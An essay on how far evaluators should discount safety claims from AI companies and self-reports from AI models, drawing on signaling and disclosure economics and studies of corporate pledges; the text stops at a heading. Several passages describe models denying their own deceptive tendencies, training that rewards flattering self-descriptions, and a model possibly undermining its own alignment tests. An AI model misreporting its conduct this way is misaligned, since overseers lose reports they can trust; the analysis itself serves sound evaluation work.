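# Discounting self-reports from AI companies and AI models that gain from the evaluator's approval

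## What is the problem, and where does it arise?

A self-report is anything a party says about its own traits, conduct or intentions. Job applicants make them, and so do firms in their annual reports. Self-reports are easy to collect and sometimes the only information available, but the author usually gains from a favorable reading and can choose the words to get one. In artificial intelligence (AI), this problem arises when companies publish statements about how dangerous their own models are, and when the models answer questions about themselves. Anyone who acts on such a statement has to decide how far to discount it, which means giving it less weight because its author would probably have made it whether or not it was true.

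### Two cases

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a long document on the testing of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. In this *System Card* (2026), the company judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Misalignment means that a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend.

Several audiences judge that claim, and the company gains something different from each. Customers decide whether to buy, and Anthropic's product announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) covers safety and alignment on the same web page as the prices, which start at $8 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Investors decide what the company is worth. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's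 stock market launch that month raised more than $81 billion, a record. Regulators and outside researchers also read the company's claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the company's case on behalf of the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms let Anthropic veto or redact their review, although the company made no redactions.

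The verdict also matters inside the company. In the summary of its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk as low for each threat it prioritized, and concluded "with this in mind" that its continued development of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. A finding of high risk would have removed a premise of its argument for continuing.

Anthropic might describe its misalignment risk as "low" even if that were false. It could do so in good faith if its tests had missed a danger. If it knew of the danger, it would have commercial reasons to make the claim anyway, and legal and reputational reasons not to. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of this risk in August from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the estimate counts somewhat in its favor, though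 both phrases are reassuring. In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) describe a situation to a language model, such as one in which its instructions press it to assert something false. They then ask in how many out of "100 situations like this" the model would do it, and the model has to reply with a single percentage. If it replies 0, it has in effect reported that it would not deceive its user.

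The judge here is a researcher, but in other cases it may be an automated grader, a developer deciding whether to release the model, or a user about to give the model access to an inbox. It is less obvious what the model gains, since it has no share price and may have no interests at all. But training made answers that graders scored highly more likely, and graders presumably give high scores to a flat denial of deceit. The model could also reply 0 when the true figure was 30 because its training text is full of descriptions of honest AI assistants, which it can repeat without knowing anything about its own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured how often each model took the action in question and compared that rate with the model's forecast.

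In both cases, the evaluated party is the company or model under judgment, and the evaluator is whoever judges it and acts on the verdict. Approval is a favorable verdict and whatever follows from it, such as a sale, a permit or a high score in training. Gaming means improving a measure without improving what it stands for. For example, a developer could train a model on the question above until it always answered 0, and the model might still deceive people as often as before. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers know about this danger, and Anthropic's February report has a heading for the claim that Goodhart's law poses little risk to the company's own alignment tests.

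### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting what comes next, and after each mistake the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is called a base model, and it can continue a scammer's pitch as readily as a safety manual.

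Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may train it further on examples chosen for a purpose, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and an answer that passes is normally correct. But a grader can't check a sentence such as "I would not deceive you" unless somebody has first measured how often the model deceives. Without that measurement, the score depends on the grader's impression of the sentence.

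Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, and they use the test scores to help decide which version to release. After building the model into a product, they keep adjusting it, partly in response to users' feedback. Approval therefore continues to influence the model long after the raters have finished their work.

Some tests ask a model about itself, as in the case above. Others put it in a situation and record what it does. In one of the nine evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used, the model answers a multiple-choice question, a user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. In another, the model acts as an airline's service agent. It has a policy of about 1,300 words to follow, tools that can change a reservation database, and a simulated customer who keeps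 demanding something the policy forbids. The database does not block forbidden changes, so the software can score the test just by logging whether the model makes the one the customer demands.

### What companies publish about safety

Most of what companies disclose about the dangers of their models appears in a few types of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

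A system card is a report that a developer releases with a model, describing the model's tests and properties. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests from users, and the model's behavior as an agent, a system that carries out computer tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar structure, with chapters on training data, use of the models inside the company, dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

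A risk report is a written argument about how much catastrophic risk a company's models pose. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, along with their safeguards, and gives an overall verdict for each category of risk. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a review in which Claude, one of the company's own models, comments on the assessment.

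These documents depend on each other and on the models they describe. The verdict of "low" in the Opus 5.5 system card refers back to the August risk report, and both come from the same company, so the second document doesn't independently confirm the first. In February, the company based its case on sabotage partly on the claim that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment. If a claim like that is wrong, the company's report repeats any false impression the model gave, however careful the staff were. Misjudging how far to trust the model therefore leads to misjudging how far to trust the company.

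Outside evaluators often start from what companies say about themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public material, including benchmark results and the companies' own documents, and a self-report survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Engagement with the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company could gain a little approval simply by responding.

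### Optimizing for approval without meaning to

Sometimes a report suits the evaluator because someone deliberately shaped it that way. An executive may cut an awkward paragraph from a draft because a share sale is near. Admitting to problems may also be a deliberate way to win approval. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, 吕 (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, interpreted Anthropic's August risk report this way. Shortly before its stock market launch, the company had disclosed a stronger unreleased model, a higher risk rating and several safety failures, which 吕 took as a signal to investors that it was still at the frontier. This is an inference about motive, and a company that merely had such things to report would have published the same. But the reading is plausible enough to show that a report need not be reassuring to win approval, since a hint of dangerous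 power that worries a regulator may please a shareholder.

Selection can produce the same fit without anyone making such a decision. For example, twenty AI companies might have founders who sincerely disagree about how dangerous the technology is. If investors and recruits prefer the founders who sound reassuring, those companies will grow and the others will shrink. After some years, most of the statements that reach the public will be reassuring, even though no founder has changed what they say. Something similar can happen with models when a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best scores.

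Training changes how a model tends to describe itself. Suppose graders compare two answers to the question of whether a model would ever deceive its user. One is "No, never." The other is "Under some kinds of pressure I might, and I cannot say how often." If the graders prefer the denial in seven comparisons out of ten, reinforcement learning makes the denial more likely without ever checking either answer against the model's conduct. Similarly, a press officer whose cautious drafts keep coming back for revision will eventually stop writing them.

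An evaluator cannot determine whether a self-report is reliable just by looking for bad faith. Penalties for false statements may deter an executive who knowingly edits a report to mislead. They have much less effect on a founder who believes every claim and whom the market has favored for believing it. It is also unclear what a penalty would mean for a model whose training has already made one answer the most likely.

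### Three ways of being wrong

A party may give a false self-report because it does not know the truth, because it shades the answer, or because it lies.

A company's ignorance of its own systems is probably easy to underrate, because from outside it looks as if the company must know what goes on in them. 吕 recounts one failure from the August risk report, in which a setting for internal use accidentally switched off a filter against dangerous biological information. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 outside contractors and some 133 million exchanges with the models. The same setting switched off the logs, so ordinary monitoring missed the fault for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse. An employee who said in the summer of 2025 that the filter covered all of this traffic would have been sincere but wrong. As for models, Blandfort and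 Pawar point out that neither pre-training nor training on people's preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

A party shades a report when it has a fair idea of how things stand but gives a more favorable version. It may leave out a qualification, round a figure down or pick the softer of two adjectives. Summarizing can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. In the February risk report, the table entry for novel chemical and biological weapons reads "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", while the sentence below the table describes risks as low for every priority threat. Someone who reads only that sentence in a news story gets the milder version. When Blandfort and Pawar questioned models, they tried to prevent shading with an optional line that asked for the model's actual behavior, "not what you think I might want to hear."

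A lie is an assertion that the party making it believes is false. Proving that a company lied usually takes internal documents or a witness. For models, researchers have a working definition that avoids the question of whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. In MASK, a test that Blandfort and Pawar included, the model first answers a question in neutral conditions. It then receives instructions that pressure it to assert the opposite, and a grader marks a lie if the new statement contradicts the earlier answer.

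The best remedy depends on which of these errors is present. More and better testing reduces ignorance. Shading tends to run in one direction, so an evaluator who knows its usual size can correct for it. An evaluator can do little about a lie without evidence that the party does not control. All three errors can produce exactly the same words. Survey researchers have a partial solution in the list experiment, which Blandfort and Pawar tried on models. The model sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many of them it would engage in. It then does the same for the list without the sensitive item, and the difference between the average counts gives the rate of the sensitive behavior without any open admission. If a model had the right figure available and withheld it, the indirect estimate should be higher than the direct answer. If it had no such figure, the two should be similar. Blandfort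 and Pawar acknowledge that even with such tools, their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

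## How far should an interested party's report be discounted?

An evaluator can work out how much a report should change their mind without knowing whether it is mistaken, slanted or a lie. That depends on how likely the party was to make the same report if it were false, and probability theory turns that likelihood into a degree of discounting. Economists, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, worked out when an interested party's words, acts or silence carry information.

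### Reassurances and admissions

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A belief of 70% corresponds to odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

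odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is 70% confident that an AI company is safe when the company states, "We are safe." If 98% of safe companies and 90% of unsafe ones would say this, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.90, or about 1.09. The odds that the company is safe rise from 2.33 to 2.54, so the evaluator's confidence is now about 72%. The company may be sincere, but its statement is very weak evidence because nearly every company in its position would have made it.

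If only 20% of unsafe companies made the statement, the likelihood ratio would be 4.9 and the evaluator's belief that the company is safe would rise to about 92%. An evaluator therefore learns more by finding out how often unsafe companies make the same statement than by studying this company's tone.

Repetition doesn't help either. Ten such statements from one author with one motive aren't separate pieces of evidence, because if the first would have appeared whether or not it was true, so would the other nine. Someone who treated them as separate would multiply the odds by 1.09 ten times and wrongly reach a belief of about 85%.

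An admission against interest, which is a statement that harms the party making it, can be strong evidence. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a particular problem, such as a safeguard that does not work. Suppose also that 30% of companies with the problem would admit it, and 1% of companies without it would report it anyway, perhaps because of a faulty test. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and an admission raises the probability of the problem from 30% to about 93%. If the company says nothing, the ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.99, and the probability falls only to about 23%. Silence is weak evidence here because most companies with the problem would also keep quiet. If 90% of them would admit it, silence would lower the probability to about 4%.

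An admission is strong evidence because only 1% of companies without a problem report one, and that figure stays low only while a false admission gains the company nothing. The journalist 吕, for example, read Anthropic's disclosure of a higher risk rating as a signal to investors. If such a gain led 20% of companies without a problem to report one, the ratio would drop to 1.5 and the belief that the company has a problem would rise only to 39%. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether the admission harms the company's standing with the audience it cares about. A language model's stock remark that it can make mistakes harms nobody's standing, and the model would probably produce it whatever its error rate.

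An admission can also be good evidence of a problem without showing that the company is candid. Managers often disclose bad news, for several reasons given in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University slides. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they withhold the news. A company that expects a leak soon loses little by confessing first. A company might also confess a small fault to make its denial of a larger one more convincing. In that case, the evaluator should believe the confession but discount the denial as much as before.

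### Cheap talk and costly signals

The claim "We are safe" is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that nobody can check and that is as easy to make when false as when true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the quantity.

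For example, suppose a company's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to give the company a rating equal to its safety, while the company wants a rating 0.1 higher. Each considers a rating that is too high as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company at 0.3 would report 0.4. But the company can truthfully report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The regulator then assigns the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both ratings, so it has no preference between the two reports. Any less safe company prefers the lower rating, and any safer one prefers the higher. With a gap of 0.1 between the ratings the two sides want, no finer set of ranges would keep the company truthful.

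If the company wants a rating 0.25 or more above what it deserves, it can't credibly report even which of the two ranges the deserved rating falls in, so its messages carry no information. The same is true if it wants the highest rating it can get, as sellers usually do, because it will then send whichever message gets the best response. Cheap talk from an AI company is therefore informative only to the extent that an undeserved good rating would hurt the company. For instance, a developer might want an accurate rating for a model that its own staff will rely on.

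A costly signal is an act that is harder for a party that lacks the claimed quality than for one that has it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea to explain why employers might pay educated workers more. If talented people find studying easier, they will get more education than others, and an employer can infer talent from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful.

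An expensive act can signal that a company is safe only if it would cost an unsafe company more. Suppose that approval is worth $10 million to any AI company. Opening a model to outside attackers for a year costs a safe company $4 million in staff time, but it costs an unsafe company $15 million because the attackers find faults that it must repair before it can sell. Only the safe company will do it, so the evaluator can trust the act. A $4 million gift to a safety charity would not help the evaluator tell the two apart, since both would pay the same amount for the same reward.

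### Silence about facts that can be checked

Many claims about AI systems take little effort to make truthfully but some effort to fake. A developer that has run a test can publish the result in enough detail for others to repeat it, or withhold it. Economists call such a report a verifiable disclosure, meaning that the party may withhold it but the evaluator can check it once it is published.

Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that withholding information can be self-defeating. In his example, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, since buyers can count the apples later, but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. By the same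 reasoning, they should assume an unlabeled box is empty. A seller who knows that buyers think this way does best to state the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never return.

This process is called unraveling, and Smith illustrates it with students whose grade averages are evenly spread between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclosed their grades, the silent students would average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing. Once they did, the average of the silent group would fall to 2.45, more students would disclose, and so on down to the lowest grades.

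Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer, and mentioned a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", his term for assuming that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavorable. In another version, the buyer has time for only some of the data, so the salesman shows the most favorable items and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. By that logic, if a company ran fifty comparable safety tests and published ten, readers should assume that none of the other forty results is better than the weakest of the ten.

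Unraveling needs claims that are precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no exact meaning. "Our model is safe" is too vague in the same way, while "The model complied with 3 of the 200 requests in this published test" is precise enough to check.

It also needs an audience that can tell when something is missing. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. The paper's best-known answer, as Smith sets it out, is that a manager sometimes has no information and no credible way of proving it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass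 for one with no news.

In the grades example, suppose that one student in five has no grade average and cannot prove that. These students would average 3.0 if anyone graded them. Smith's equation then gives a cut-off of about 2.62. Students above it disclose their grades, those below it stay silent, and employers credit every silent student with 2.62, which is more than any student hiding a grade has earned. If half the students had no grades, the cut-off would rise to about 2.83, and a larger share of the students with grades could hide them.

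Outsiders often do not know whether an AI company has tested for a particular danger. A company with an alarming result can therefore stay silent and look like one that never ran the test, and an evaluator who assumed the worst of every silent company would misjudge many. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that the cut-off for disclosure falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. So a list of the tests a company has run would be useful even without the results, because it would make silence about any one of them easier to interpret.

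Companies may also have good reasons to withhold a favorable result, such as protecting a trade secret or preventing others from gaming the test. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organizations that use algorithms to make decisions about people can also invoke such reasons to avoid scrutiny, and that regulators should not take them at face value. They propose that regulators first ask for information that reveals little, such as how often a system errs and how its errors are distributed across groups. A suspicious pattern would then oblige the organization to explain itself or disclose more. An evaluator who cannot compel disclosure has more reason to be suspicious when a company refuses to publish even harmless summary figures than when it withholds the details of a test for biological weapons.

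### Exaggeration that everyone expects

A party can usually stretch the truth, but not freely. It may risk an audit and a legal penalty, have to work to make the numbers look right, or simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who always wants to seem better than it is but faces stronger deterrents to bigger lies. Almost every sender in the model exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts, so the exaggeration does not systematically fool anyone.

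Suppose every company adds 10 points to its true safety score. An evaluator who knows this subtracts 10 and recovers the true score. A company that reported its true score of 70 would get credit for only 60, so even a company that would prefer to be accurate has to inflate. Sobel (2019) writes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that lies "need not be deceptive", and this case is an example. The reports are literally false, but an informed audience draws the right conclusion from them, while someone who takes them literally is still misled.

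Subtraction fails at the top of the scale. If 100 is the highest possible score, companies with true scores of 90, 95 and 99 will all report 100, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Kartik found some bunching of this kind however strong the deterrent to lying, though it shrinks as the deterrent grows. When almost nothing deters lying, a large share of senders make the highest claims. A language model that answers 0% to every question about its own misconduct has also reached the end of the scale, so no correction will let the evaluator distinguish it from a model for which 0% is true.

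### When some parties exaggerate more than others

Exaggeration misleads evaluators more when its size varies between companies. Suppose company A has a true score of 60 and adds 20, while company B has a true score of 75 and adds 5. Both report 80. An evaluator who knows that companies add 12.5 points on average will subtract that amount and rate both at 67.5, which is too high for A and too low for B. No other adjustment based on the reports alone could separate the two companies, because their reports are identical.

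The economists Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, built a model of this problem and asked how much an evaluator should rely on such reports. They describe the report by the equation

x = η + mβγ

where x is the report and η is the true quality that the evaluator wants to know. The party's gaming ability, γ, measures how readily it distorts its report when distortion pays. The manipulability of the report, m, is the same for everyone. The weight β is how strongly the evaluator's verdict depends on the report. The verdict is βx plus a constant.

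The term mβγ comes from weighing what a party gains by exaggerating against what it loses. Each extra point in the report raises the verdict by β. A party that adds b points loses b²/(2mγ), so its loss from one more point is b/(mγ). The party keeps adding points until this loss equals β, which happens when b = mβγ. The party therefore exaggerates more when the evaluator gives its report more weight. If the evaluator gave the report no weight (β = 0), the party would report honestly, but the evaluator would not be using the report.

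Frankel and Kartik also allow the equation to be read as an assumption about behavior that doesn't require deliberate choice, so it can be applied to a language model. β is then how strongly training rewards a favorable self-description, and γ is how far a given model's answers shift in response.

The evaluator's loss is the average squared gap between the verdict and the true quality. The constant in the verdict takes care of average exaggeration, just as the evaluator of the previous example subtracted 10 points. Only the variation in gaming ability does harm. In the simplest case, true quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, they are uncorrelated, and m is 1. The loss is then

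(1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² is the loss from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and β⁴ is the loss from letting gaming affect the verdict. The second term rises so steeply because a larger weight both encourages parties to exaggerate more and lets more of that exaggeration into the verdict.

| Weight on the report (β) | Loss from neglecting quality | Loss from gaming | Total loss |
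|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full trust) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent) | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0 (total disregard) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Full trust and total disregard are equally bad. An evaluator who starts with full trust will notice that the reports have become unreliable, and the best weight for those reports is 0.5. Once the evaluator lowers the weight to 0.5, the parties gain less from exaggerating, so they exaggerate less and the best weight rises to 0.8. After several rounds of adjustment, the weight settles near 0.68, which is the best weight for the reports that the parties make in response to it.

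Frankel and Kartik proved that the evaluator can do better by using a lower weight than this self-consistent one. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 loses very little information, and the resulting drop in gaming is a substantial benefit. The best weight is about 0.59, which cuts the loss by roughly 9%. The gain can be much larger if the parties that game most also tend to have the lowest quality, which Frankel and Kartik think is plausible for sellers who buy fake reviews.

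However, the evaluator has to commit to the lower weight in advance. Once the parties have responded to a weight of 0.59, their reports are informative enough to justify 0.74, so raising the weight would improve the current verdict. If the parties expect the evaluator to raise it, they will exaggerate more from the start, and the weight will return to 0.68. A regulator can commit by publishing a scoring rule. Customers choosing between AI products mostly can't, since a customer who ignores useful data just chooses worse than the others. Frankel and Kartik make this point about colleges that use test scores and banks that use credit data.

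The right discount also depends on how easy the report is to manipulate. In the same case, the best weight is 0.98 when m is 0.1 and 0.42 when m is 2. An evaluator with several sources should shift weight toward the ones that are harder to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that lenders give relatively more weight to the length of a credit history than to current borrowing if the history is harder for borrowers to change.

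These figures hold for a simple model in which the verdict is a straight-line function of the report and gaming produces nothing of value. The advice can reverse if the evaluator wants to measure gaming ability. When m is 1, it reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to estimate. A researcher who wants to know how skillfully a model can please a grader might therefore raise the rewards for doing so.

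The evaluator must also find out how much each party exaggerates, which reports alone do not reveal. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) studied private insurers in Medicare, the American public health program for older people, which pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. In one of their numerical examples, an insurer reports that 10% of its patients have a certain illness when 5% do. Another insurer, whose patients are sicker, reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. Someone who saw only the reports would suspect the second insurer, although the first exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the reports set only a limit on how willing an insurer is to exaggerate. But an evaluator can rank insurers by that willingness by estimating what each would have reported for similar patients.

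An evaluator of AI companies could use this method by giving two developers the same test transcripts and comparing their risk ratings. A consistent gap would show which developer is more lenient, but not whose ratings are right. Models are easier to compare this way because researchers can put them all in the same situations, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

### Is discounting fair?

When a company says "we are safe" and readers have to take its word, its motives matter because they affect how likely it would be to say so if the statement were false. In Milgrom's model, a buyer who reasons consistently "takes the salesman's motives into account." The objection that discounting is a fallacy, because it judges a claim by its author's motives instead of its merits, would be fair if the company had offered an argument that readers could check. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote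 it, and the same is true of a test that anyone can repeat.

The objection is right on two points. It is wrong to infer that a claim is false because its author profits from it, since the motive makes the author's word weaker evidence but doesn't change the facts. It is also wrong to discount only one side's claims. A rival developer, a journalist with a story to sell and a campaign group that raises money by alarming people all have reasons to report danger, so their unsupported warnings deserve the same discount. When an interested party supplies evidence that others can check, the evaluator should accept what it establishes and be suspicious only about what the party may have left out.

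A second objection, that discounting a company's claim means believing the opposite, is mistaken. In the opening example, the company's reassurance still raised the evaluator's belief slightly, from 70% to 72%. Discounting it completely, with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, would have left the belief at 70%. Frankel and Kartik proved that in their main model the best weight on a report is always above zero, so an evaluator never gains by treating the report as evidence for the opposite.

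A denial counts against a company only if unsafe companies are more likely to issue it than safe ones. Suppose that 60% of companies with a problem would publicly deny it, but only 20% of companies without one would. A denial would then lower the evaluator's belief that the company is safe from 70% to about 44%. Denials may sometimes follow this pattern, for instance when a company denies an accusation that nobody has yet made. But an evaluator needs evidence about how companies with and without problems behave to draw that conclusion, and can't infer it just from the company having something to gain.

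## What have other industries shown about pledges and paid auditors?

AI companies are too few and too young to show how often those with poor records give the same assurances as the rest. Older industries have years of fines, emissions figures and inspection reports, and researchers have checked some corporate promises against these records. Economists have also run a large experiment on auditors paid by the companies they audit.

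### A pledge from 181 chief executives

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation". The group had maintained since 1997 that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed themselves to all their stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders, and promised to protect the environment.

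The statement created no enforceable duties, and the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that almost none of the chief executives who signed it had asked their boards for approval. Although this makes the statement look like empty talk, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that signing it was a credible signal. An executive who signs insincerely is more likely to break the promise later, and so runs a greater risk of public shaming than one who means it.

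*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the signatories' records with those of similar companies. Of the 181 signatories, 141 were listed American companies with financial data for both 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the signing. Because the signatories are among the largest companies in their industries, Raghunandan and Rajgopal weighted 3,961 other companies, giving more weight to those most like the signatories. The weighted group resembled the signatories in market value, profitability, growth, debt, foreign sales and several other respects.

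Their main source was Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. After weighting, about 54% of companies had at least one violation in a given year. The signatories did worse than their peers on most of the measures that relate to the pledge:

| Outcome | Signatories compared with peers | Change relative to peers after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 21.2 percentage points more likely | No clear change |
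| Labor violation | 14.3 points more likely | No clear change |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | No clear change |
| Total carbon emissions | About 52% higher | Fell by about 12% |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue | Higher, by about half the sample average | No clear change |
| Subsidy awarded to the individual company | 19.9 points more likely | Not tested |

The emissions figures cover a company's own operations and the energy it buys. Total emissions fell after the signing, but emissions per dollar of revenue did not. Raghunandan and Rajgopal conclude that the signatories probably produced less, or shrank, rather than becoming cleaner. The subsidy comparison stops in 2018 because later data were incomplete.

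They also report that signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as their peers, but that figure appears to be a mistake. It matches a coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of spending, where 4.4 does not mean 4.4 times as much. The gap is also much smaller among companies that lobbied at all. The signatories did lobby more, but it is unclear how much more.

The signatories did resemble their peers in major settlements over wages and discrimination, penalties for financial misconduct, chief executives' pay and board independence. Many of the violations in the database also carried small fines. The median penalty for a workplace safety violation was less than $10,000, although Raghunandan and Rajgopal point out that the law caps such fines and that the safety agency cannot impose a larger fine when a worker dies.

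The finding that signatories did not improve is weaker than the finding that they started out worse. The estimated gap in violations narrowed by about 3 points after the signing, but the margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 16 points to a widening of about 9, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The year after the signing was also the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Raghunandan and Rajgopal again found no clear change when they compared 2017–18 with 2020–21, but neither analysis would have detected slower reforms.

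Another 59 companies signed between the original announcement and November 2022. By then they could see that signing had harmed no one, so they risked even less by doing it. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had data for 40 of them and found no clear difference between their records and those of their peers. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that the executives who signed first, at more risk to their reputations, ran better companies than those who signed later.

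### A second study with a different answer

Dammann and Lawrence compared the signatories with other American public companies and concluded that the pledge was more than empty talk. One test was whether a company stopped doing business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They regarded leaving as a sign of commitment to human dignity, which the statement mentions repeatedly. An otherwise average company was 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave if its chief executive had signed in 2019.

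The difference is small in absolute terms, but few companies in the sample left Russia at all. The published coefficients imply that an average company had only about a 1% chance of leaving, presumably because most had no Russian business to give up. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a multinational is more likely to have a Russian subsidiary than a company that sells only at home, and was probably also more likely to sign. Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for total sales, assets and number of employees, but not for foreign sales, which Raghunandan and Rajgopal took into account. A comparison limited to companies that operated in Russia before the war would be a better test.

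Dammann and Lawrence also compared companies' scores from Refinitiv, a financial data provider that rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. In 2019 the signatories scored higher than other companies in six of seven categories, by roughly 7 to 17 points out of 100, and they still scored higher in the same six in 2021. There was less evidence that the signatories improved more than other companies. Their scores for treatment of communities rose faster, and so did their scores for treatment of employees, though the second result weakened when Dammann and Lawrence varied the method. None of the signatories' environmental scores rose faster.

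Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories scored about 11 points higher than their peers in Refinitiv's ratings. The two studies' findings on ratings are therefore largely consistent, and the disagreement is over what a rating measures. Dammann and Lawrence accept that this is controversial, but reply that some investors care about ratings, so a signature that predicts them is useful. That is a reasonable answer for an investor who wants to own highly rated companies, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the companies underpay their workers.

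The comparison groups differ too. Raghunandan and Rajgopal gave most weight to companies that resembled the signatories. Dammann and Lawrence included companies of all sizes and used a formula to adjust for the differences, which works only if the formula describes the effect of size correctly. Being large can make a company look worse on violations but better on ratings, because it has more workplaces for inspectors to visit and more staff to write the reports that rating agencies read. Size probably does not explain the whole gap in violations, since the gap remained when Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched companies by number of employees instead of market value.

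Both studies may also be right about the conduct they examined. Leaving Russia was a single decision on a prominent issue, and customers and journalists could easily see what a company had done. Labor violations happen in thousands of ordinary workplaces where few readers of the statement will ever look. Dammann and Lawrence think the pledge is informative at least partly because companies fear public shaming. If so, the pledge should predict visible conduct better than conduct that only an inspector sees. But neither study can show that signing changed what a company did, because the companies chose whether to sign.

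The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Dammann and Lawrence found that the signatories' shares gained 0.5 to 0.7% more than other companies' in the two days from the announcement, which might mean investors took the pledge seriously. But they found differences at least as large on 9% of trading days in 2019, and the result disappeared when they allowed for the tendency of similar shares to move together. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no clear reaction in the first few days.

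### Ratings that reward disclosure

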